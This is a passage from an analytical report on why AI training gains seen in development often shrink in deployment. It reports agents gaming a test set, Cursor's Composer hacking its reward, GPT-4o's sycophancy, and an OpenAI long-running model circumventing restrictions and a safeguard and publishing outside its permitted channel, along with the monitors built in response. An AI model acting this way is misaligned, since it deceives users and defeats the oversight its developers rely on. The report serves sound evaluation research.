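RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Wang and colleagues, whose company makes it, report that it transferred best, but their transfer score includes the twelve tasks already used for optimization. On the ten new tasks alone, Meta Harness, which has no such rule, did slightly better. RELAI-VCL's advantage appeared in the second round, when it improved further and Meta Harness got worse. They report that every new Meta Harness candidate in that round did worse than the existing agent, so a simple rule to keep the existing agent would have avoided the loss. The experiment supports checking for regressions during the search, but it included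 too few attempts to rank the products.

### AI agents that search for training methods

In April 2026 Anthropic published a search at a higher level, in which AI agents looked for a better way to train models. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, where a strong model has to learn from the unreliable labels of a weaker one. Researchers study it as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered:

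PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

A student scores 0 if it does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after learning from correct labels.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The student's task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

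The team calls the data behind this figure a held-out test set, but the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made it a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score highest and used it to train the next. Others changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The team could suppress such tricks only by limiting agents to about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the test, but 0.97 is still a development score in the sense used here.

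Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports a more demanding test on new data, in which the researchers could adjust the methods' settings but not the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human result on code. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It depended on the student model making fairly good predictions before training, and the model's predictions on code were much weaker.

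The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, with data on which chat replies people find more helpful. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues give its PGR as 0.78, well below the best.

That method first asks the strong model which reply it prefers, wording the question several ways and showing the replies in both orders. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong in each kind of case, combines the teacher's label with the strong model's preference, and trains on the corrected labels. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences badly, because they asked only for a one-letter answer and never let the model reason first. Anthropic's broader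 explanation is that the agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they are given.

Both explanations are plausible, and the test covered only one method, one dataset and one way of reading the model's preferences, which is too narrow to decide between them. The 0.5 points are also not on the PGR scale, so they can't be used to calculate how much of the gain was retained. A large development gain did not carry over to production on the first attempt, but the experiment doesn't establish whether the best method's gain would have.

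An ordinary test on different data would not have caught all the narrow methods. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem is usually right and ignored the teacher. Methods that exploited such patterns also scored well on the separate tests the team had built to detect them, because the same patterns held there. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend searching over several domains at once and testing on entirely new datasets.

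In August 2026 Anthropic reported a follow-up closer to that advice. Claude agents searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, usually with three to five benchmarks for each. The best methods also worked on benchmarks withheld from the search, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

This measure was the share of the gap to a perfect alignment score that a method closed, not task accuracy. The team considered ability only as a constraint, rejecting methods that lowered scores on a chosen set of capability tests. The result therefore doesn't overturn the April finding on Sonnet 4. Searching against several benchmarks may have helped the methods transfer. The different goal may also have helped, because teaching a model not to flatter could require less than teaching it to recognize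 the better of two replies. The agents also relied on well-tried ideas, and 98 per cent of their proposals for reducing flattery used one published technique, training the model on its own unflattering answers.

Anthropic also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Anthropic did not test whether such gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

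## How tasks and users in deployment differ from the development set

Researchers chose the tasks in nearly every test described so far, whereas users choose them in deployment. As in the earlier example of spreadsheets and letters, a different mix of tasks can shrink a gain even if the improvement on each kind of task carries over in full. It can also turn a gain into a loss.

### One update, three mixes of tasks

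If every task belongs to one type, the overall gain is the sum over the types of

(share of tasks of that type) × (change in success rate on that type)

Suppose an update to a programming assistant raises its success rate by 10 points on bug fixes and lowers it by 4 points on documentation.

| Bug fixes (% of tasks) | Documentation (% of tasks) | Overall gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 8.0 − 0.8 = 7.2 |
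| 40 | 60 | 4.0 − 2.4 = 1.6 |
| 20 | 80 | 2.0 − 3.2 = −1.2 |

The gain disappears when bug fixes fall to about 29 per cent of the tasks. A developer whose development set has the first mix will report a gain of 7.2 points, while a customer who mostly writes documentation gets a slightly worse product.

Even a developer who knows the real mix before release, for instance from past conversations, may get an imprecise estimate from the formula, because the task types that matter most to users may be rare in the development set. In the first mix, only 40 of 200 development tasks are documentation. Under the earlier assumptions (60 per cent success and scores correlated at 0.7), the standard error of the overall gain is 2.7 points when task types are weighted by their development shares and 4.8 points when they are weighted by the last mix. The predicted loss of 1.2 points would be indistinguishable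 from zero. Adding documentation tasks would help more than adding tasks of all types.

The formula also assumes that the change within each type is the same in deployment. If users' documentation requests are longer or vaguer than those in the development set, the loss may not be 4 points, and reweighting can't correct for that.

### How much real prompts vary

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this variation with WildChat, a collection of real user conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They took the first prompt and reply from 479,000 English conversations and grouped them by time, by type of user (how early people joined and how often they wrote) and by place. They then made 192 pairs, each with training prompts from one group and test prompts from another.

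The study fine-tuned each of three base models on each of 27 training sets and evaluated the resulting 81 models on 57,600 prompts. Its total of 4.68 million training prompts counts many prompts more than once.

Seegmiller and Preum compared two groups of prompts using four measures. MAUVE represents each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, sorts the prompts into clusters and compares how the two groups are spread across the clusters. A score near 1 means the groups are alike. The Δ-score measures how typical the new prompts are of the old group, and BLEU counts shared words and phrases. Perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts the new prompts, hardly distinguished the real shifts from random samples.

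The experiment compared two copies of each base model, one trained on prompts from the same group as the test and one trained on prompts from the other group. GPT-4o judged which copy gave the better reply. The table shows how often the copy trained on the other group lost, won or tied.

| Training and test prompts differ in | MAUVE | Lost (%) | Won (%) | Tied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | | | |
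| Type of user | 0.61 | 87 | 2 | 9 |
| Time | 0.54 | 44 | 37 | 16 |
| Place | 0.05 | 88 | 1 | 9 |

The paper's headline figure, an average loss of 73 per cent, is the share of these contests that the mismatched copy lost, not a fall in accuracy. Two equally good models with the same number of ties would each lose about 41 per cent of the contests on average, so a loss rate of 44 per cent is only a small disadvantage. The study did not compare either copy with the untrained model. Both copies could be much better than that model, in which case most of the gain would have survived the shift.

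The measured difference between sets of prompts does not explain the results well. Prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different times, yet the loss rate was twice as high across user types. One reason may be that the model copies compared over time shared much of their training material. For a test on the seventh month, the better-matched copy was trained on a random sample from the first seven months, so most of its prompts were older.

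The lopsided results may also partly reflect repetition by heavy users. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts and found variations of one template several times among the high-volume users. If one person's template appeared in both the training and test prompts, the matched copy had trained on almost the same request from the same person. A developer can guard against this by splitting development and test data by user, so that no one's prompts appear in both.

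### What happens between the model and the user

A benchmark question usually contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a user has to decide what to tell the model and what to do with its reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

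Researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. The researchers also gave the study's scenarios directly to the models.

| Group | Model alone named a relevant condition (%) | Model named one when talking to a user (%) | Relevant conditions users listed (average, 95% interval) |
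|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | | | 0.55–0.67 |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, significantly worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right response in 56.3 per cent of cases on average, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2 per cent, about the same as the control group.

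Part of the loss came from people giving the model incomplete information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the team read closely, the opening message left out necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

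The rest came from how people used the replies. A model mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were relevant. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7 per cent were relevant, so people were barely better than chance at picking the relevant suggestions.

Neither exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for real users, predicted these results. A model could score above 80 per cent on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions for which its users scored below 20 per cent. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, and they did well on different scenarios from real people. Self-training on simulated users could therefore improve a model at conversations that real users don't have.

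The study's participants only imagined having symptoms, and the models date from 2024. The study also compares levels of performance, so it can't show how much of a training gain would reach users. It does show that a model tested alone can score almost perfectly while people using it get most cases wrong, and raising the model's score further would not address the main problem.

Different users can get very different results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model named the correct top diagnosis in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. Medical students probably know better than lay users which details matter and which suggestions to trust. But the cases also differed. One was a rare disease that no student in the control group diagnosed,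 which left much more room for a model to help than a common cold would.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

Programming benchmarks have a similar gap, because a project's maintainers want more from a change than that it passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review AI-written solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

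The reviewers also looked at changes written by people that the projects had accepted years earlier, and this time accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the benchmark score and the acceptance rate from 35 points to 24, but roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests would still not have been accepted. The reviewers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, and others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

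METR assumed that any change that failed the tests would also fail review. In a small check, it found that the tests had wrongly rejected a solution for one of 27 tasks. OpenAI's audit of the harder tasks in the same benchmark found many tests that reject correct solutions, so the true gap may be narrower.

The models were also at a disadvantage in the comparison because they had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

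A constant gap between two scores would not reduce the gain from one model to the next, so the rate at which each score rose is more relevant. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, the acceptance rate rose faster than the benchmark score. This is weak evidence that maintainer acceptance improves less than benchmark scores do.

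Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's work, because most of the additional passes had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more tasks than Opus 4, but improved mainly in code quality. A developer watching the tests would have thought that the step from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 was much larger than the step from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5. A self-training loop that uses tests as its verifier also misses differences in code quality, and does so in every round.

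### Letting users select the training data

One response to these differences is to train on data from deployment. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) simulated a simple version, in which people share the outputs that worked and the developer trains the next model on them. Qwen3 4B attempted 1,000 planning puzzles of each of three kinds, and a program standing in for the users checked every plan. The team kept the shortest valid plan for each puzzle, added the plans kept from earlier generations of the model, and trained the next generation on them all.

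| Puzzle | Solved at first, of 1,000 | Solved after five generations |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks) | 52 | 154 |
| Rovers (scheduling robots on Mars) | 41 | 206 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to their goals) | 33 | 97 |

Later models also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, the original model's plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35. Selecting which outputs to train on mattered more than the amount of data. The fifth generation solved 154 Blocksworld puzzles after training on 356 selected outputs, but only 79 after training on 4,017 outputs without selection.

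These are development gains because the test puzzles were also the training puzzles. Unlike real users, the program always gave correct verdicts.

The paper's mathematical result applies more widely. Suppose the model writes N plans, and give each plan a reward R of 1 if the users keep it and 0 if they don't. REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning, moves the model's weights in the direction

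(1/N) × Σ R × ∇ log P(plan | task)

where ∇ log P(plan | task) is the direction that most quickly makes that plan more probable. Rejected plans add zero to the sum. If users keep K plans, the result is K/N times the average direction for those K plans, and ordinary fine-tuning on them follows the same average. The factor K/N changes only the size of the step. Fine-tuning on what users keep is therefore reinforcement learning with their approval as the reward, even if nobody intended it. Plans from earlier generations fit the same formula with an extra weight, the old model's probability of writing the plan divided by the current model's.

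The proof assumes that a plan's reward depends only on the plan and its task. Keeping the shortest of several valid plans breaks that assumption, so the experiment matches the theory only approximately.

Corrêa and colleagues warn that such a hidden reward could work against a model's safety training. An update to GPT-4o that gave too much weight to users' approval is a real example of the wider problem. Users may also be poor judges of correctness. In the medical study, the conditions people chose were relevant only 4.7 points more often than the conditions the models suggested. A model trained to treat those choices as correct answers would learn little medicine.

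### Training on live product signals

Cursor, a company that makes a programming editor, trains on its users' reactions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe the method for Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

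0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model does best by suggesting something only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Cursor releases a new version and collects the reactions to it within two hours, because this kind of training needs data from the current model.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the improvement came from showing users fewer unwanted suggestions. Programmers may value that a great deal, but it doesn't show that the model became better at predicting edits.

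A high acceptance rate can also come from easy suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on this rate could favour many short, simple completions. GitHub therefore also began to optimize for other measures, including the number of accepted characters that stay in the code, which rose by 20 per cent.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a laboratory can simulate a user's computer much more easily than it can simulate the user. The method can produce a new version of Composer every five hours. Before release, each version must pass tests including CursorBench, whose tasks come from real Cursor sessions, according to the research organization Epoch AI.

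Composer exploited flaws in the reward even with real users. The team at first discarded attempts in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. In both cases, the reward could rise while users got less done. The team fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures, and noticed the second because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code.

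Cursor also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. The new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and waiting time fell by 10.3 per cent. This is the nearest thing to a deployment gain in the accounts above, and comparing the versions directly avoids the problem of testing the old one on different tasks. But Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The shorter wait may itself have made users less dissatisfied, and edits can stay in the code because nobody has noticed their mistakes.

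None of the studies or company accounts discussed so far measures a self-trained model's accuracy on real users' tasks before and after training. Such a measurement may exist, perhaps privately within a company. It would be expensive because users' tasks have no answer keys, so experts would have to grade a random sample of each version's answers without knowing which version produced them. GitHub tests new models offline, then on its own staff and finally in A/B experiments, so ordinary product development already creates the comparison groups such a study needs.

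## Failures that pre-release checks missed

An update can pass a developer's benchmarks, do well in an A/B test and still disappoint users within days. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of three cases between April 2025 and July 2026 in which their checks missed a problem. These accounts show how checks can miss problems, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because companies rarely write about updates that went well.

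### GPT-4o and the reward for pleasing users

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025, and OpenAI had updated it several times. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that for these updates, engineers test many small training changes separately and then combine them in one model. The changes in April 2025 included better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward during reinforcement learning, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's replies.

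The combined model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test mathematics, programming, chat and personality. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI had made many candidate versions and had users try the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

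OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says these testers were more worried about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged the behaviour, although its release process had no test for it. The company released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it.

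The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that the model praised them excessively. When one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, the model replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI found that the model also fuelled users' anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

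The A/B test was unlikely to expose flattery as a problem because it relied on users' approval, the same kind of evidence as the new reward. Training had made the model better at winning that approval, and the test confirmed it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. An A/B test that lasts only a few days can have the same weakness, since users may like flattery at first but find it irritating later.

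Later experiments suggest that users' ratings reveal little about sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions and tested it on questions where a user keeps arguing for a wrong answer. Its accuracy was 81.9 per cent when told to put accuracy first, 59.6 per cent without special instructions and 8.7 per cent when told to put agreement first. Nearly 400 people then used one of these versions, or a mildly agreeable one, to discuss policy or improve an email. They rated the accuracy-first version as the least respectful and satisfying. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the version without special instructions and the agreement-first version. These tasks gave people little chance to notice factual errors, but so do many conversations with a chatbot.

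Other studies found a similar preference. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

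The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers' doubts. OpenAI agreed that it had made the wrong decision. But one launch isn't enough to show how much weight such doubts deserve, because that depends on how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results are good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version it rolled back to was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test usually compares a new version only with the current one, so a series of updates that each look acceptable can add up to a large change.

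A little over three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a more lasting remedy. The company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On fixed prompts, the main GPT-5 model had a sycophancy score of 0.052, 64 per cent lower than the latest GPT-4o's 0.145. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent for paying users.

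Developers rarely publish measurements of the same behaviour both offline and in deployment, and here the improvement appears in both. But the two measures may use different scales, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides this reward. If the same automated grader supplied the reward and the measurements, part of the improvement may also come from learning to satisfy that grader.

### Claude Code and three changes around the model

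In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Internal tests had found slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the lower intelligence. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default.

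The change of 26 March contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, which gives the model a record of why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's pause, Anthropic wanted the software to delete old reasoning once, but the software deleted it again at every later turn. The model lost more and more of that record as it worked, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

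The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug caused problems only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

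The last change was an instruction to be brief. Opus 4.7 is wordier than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal testing found no regressions, and the line was released with the new model on 16 April. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to measure each one's effect. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

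InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* calls this a 3 per cent drop in quality, but the figure comes from only one evaluation. The worst result in a large suite tends to look bad partly by chance, just as the best of twenty versions tends to look good. Chance is a less likely explanation because both models dropped, but Anthropic gives no margin of error.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It says that specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find the causes. InfoQ also describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before researching the problem. This pattern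 fits the causes Anthropic identified, though the company's account does not confirm all her claims.

The problems did not come from the models' weights, so no test of the models alone could have caught them. The changes did not affect Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models, so a benchmark run through the API would have shown no problem.

Anthropic promised to have more staff use the exact version customers get, to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, and to release risky changes gradually. It also reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code. With access to the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it is one bug in code Anthropic already knew was faulty, so it is little evidence of how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in routine use.

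### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

Anthropic does not say how much the lost reasoning lowered Claude Code's success rate, but results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark show how much a harness can affect performance. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its scores depend partly on how many actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the day OpenAI launched the model, gives the model's scores in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction).

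| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings, but even at equal effort the gap is at least 35.9 points. Preserved reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because with reasoning effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the gap is 61.5 points. Much of that 61.5-point gap may come from how the adapter handles the history of the game.

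OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, much as the Claude Code bug did by accident, and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older messages, as it does in ChatGPT, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

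A benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness, so a gain is meaningful only if both versions used the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent in the Standard harness. That comparison suggests a gain of 92 points, but the gain is 55 points when both models use the Standard harness.

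Which harness to use depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms. OpenAI recommends evaluations that use its own settings, which also raise its scores. Its advice is still sound for predicting how a model will do in a product that uses those settings.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI trained another model to work alone for very long periods, and it disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited, monitored internal use of this model revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had missed.

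When a restriction blocked them, earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user, but the new model often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it published results outside the company although its instructions limited it to an internal channel. In another, it got past a safeguard while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. Controls that approve or block single actions were a poor defence, because each step could look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

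OpenAI noticed these incidents because it was monitoring the trial, and paused access to the model. It then turned the failures into new adversarial evaluations. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, which its models had been worse at, and built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it.

To test the monitor, OpenAI reconstructed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model in them with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, as of 20 July 2026, it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

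OpenAI gives no counts for this test. Because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction, the model did not always attempt the original misbehaviour, so the monitor sometimes had nothing to catch. OpenAI says that improving on evaluations based on real incidents led to safer behaviour in production. If so, a gain made in development carried over to deployment, but the company publishes no figures for it.

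OpenAI took a similar approach after July 2026, when its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It built a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none.

A model that passes all 100 cases in a test based on a past incident could still have a true failure rate of about 3 per cent. It may also behave better because it recognizes the test. Once developers use the test to train a model or choose between versions, its results are weaker evidence of how the model will handle unfamiliar kinds of incident, though the test can still help prevent the same kind from happening again.

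### Why more tests of the same kind would not have helped

A larger test set reduces noise, but noise was not the main problem in these cases. Nobody had measured flattery in GPT-4o, so OpenAI would have learned nothing about it by adding thousands of mathematics and programming problems.

Interactions between changes are hard to test because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten changes that can each be included or left out make 1,024 possible versions. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had each looked beneficial separately, and Anthropic's brevity instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Testing the final combination avoids having to test every version, but OpenAI tested the final combination and still missed the model's sycophancy because it had no measure for it.

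The caching bug depended on a rare condition, a session resuming after an hour's pause. If one in fifty real sessions did this, a random sample of 200 would include about four, and the chance of including none would be under 2 per cent. But a benchmark whose tasks all run without a pause would miss the bug, whether it had 200 tasks or 2,000.

Short tests can also miss failures that occur in long runs. If a model takes an unauthorized step on average once in 10,000 actions, a test of 50 actions has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including such a step, while a run of 5,000 actions has about a 39 per cent chance. If the rate never changed, a hundred short tests would be as informative as one long run. But if models forget their instructions as a run goes on, the rate rises, and even many short tests will underestimate the risk.

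Of the three cases, only GPT-4o's was mainly a failure of a training gain. The model got better at something its training rewarded, and users were worse off as a result. The long-running model's failures came partly from training, because the persistence that helped it solve hard problems also led it to work around restrictions. They also came partly from the product, whose controls checked only one action at a time. The three Claude Code faults came entirely from the product.

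A fault in the product can also hide a real training gain. Opus 4.7 and the brevity instruction reached users on the same day. For the next four days, anyone comparing the new Claude Code with the old one measured the new model's gain minus the loss caused by the instruction. Running both models with and without the instruction would separate the two effects.

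## Replaying real conversations with the new model before release

A benchmark tests only what its makers thought to include. To cover more of what users do, a developer can take past conversations with the current model and have the unreleased model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses this method, called deployment simulation, on ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release.

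### The five steps

The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keeps everything that came before each message, and deletes everything that came after. The new model then writes a reply to each message. For example, if a user asked GPT-5.2 about a tax form, got an answer and then asked for the total, the new model sees both questions and GPT-5.2's answer, and answers the second question.

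Third, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer isn't yet tracking. Fourth, the developer adds any new kinds to the list, finalises the instructions for an automated grader in each category and uses the share of replies flagged as the forecast. Fifth, after release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the share flagged with the forecast.

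The simulation covers a single reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement. The new model also continues a conversation that the old one began, so the method could miss a fault that builds up over many of the new model's own replies.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, including disallowed content such as harassment and misaligned actions such as lying about what a tool returned. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attachments and the programming agent Codex, so the results may not apply to those uses.

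The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the main forecasts without having seen the outcomes, but not entirely before the release.

Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the problem would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases over three releases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, were right in seven of the 13. Three of their six misses were for extremism, where the tests showed no change because no model failed any of the prompts. Without extremism, the simulation was right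 in nine of ten cases and the usual tests in seven. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests in 16.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. The table shows six of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000.

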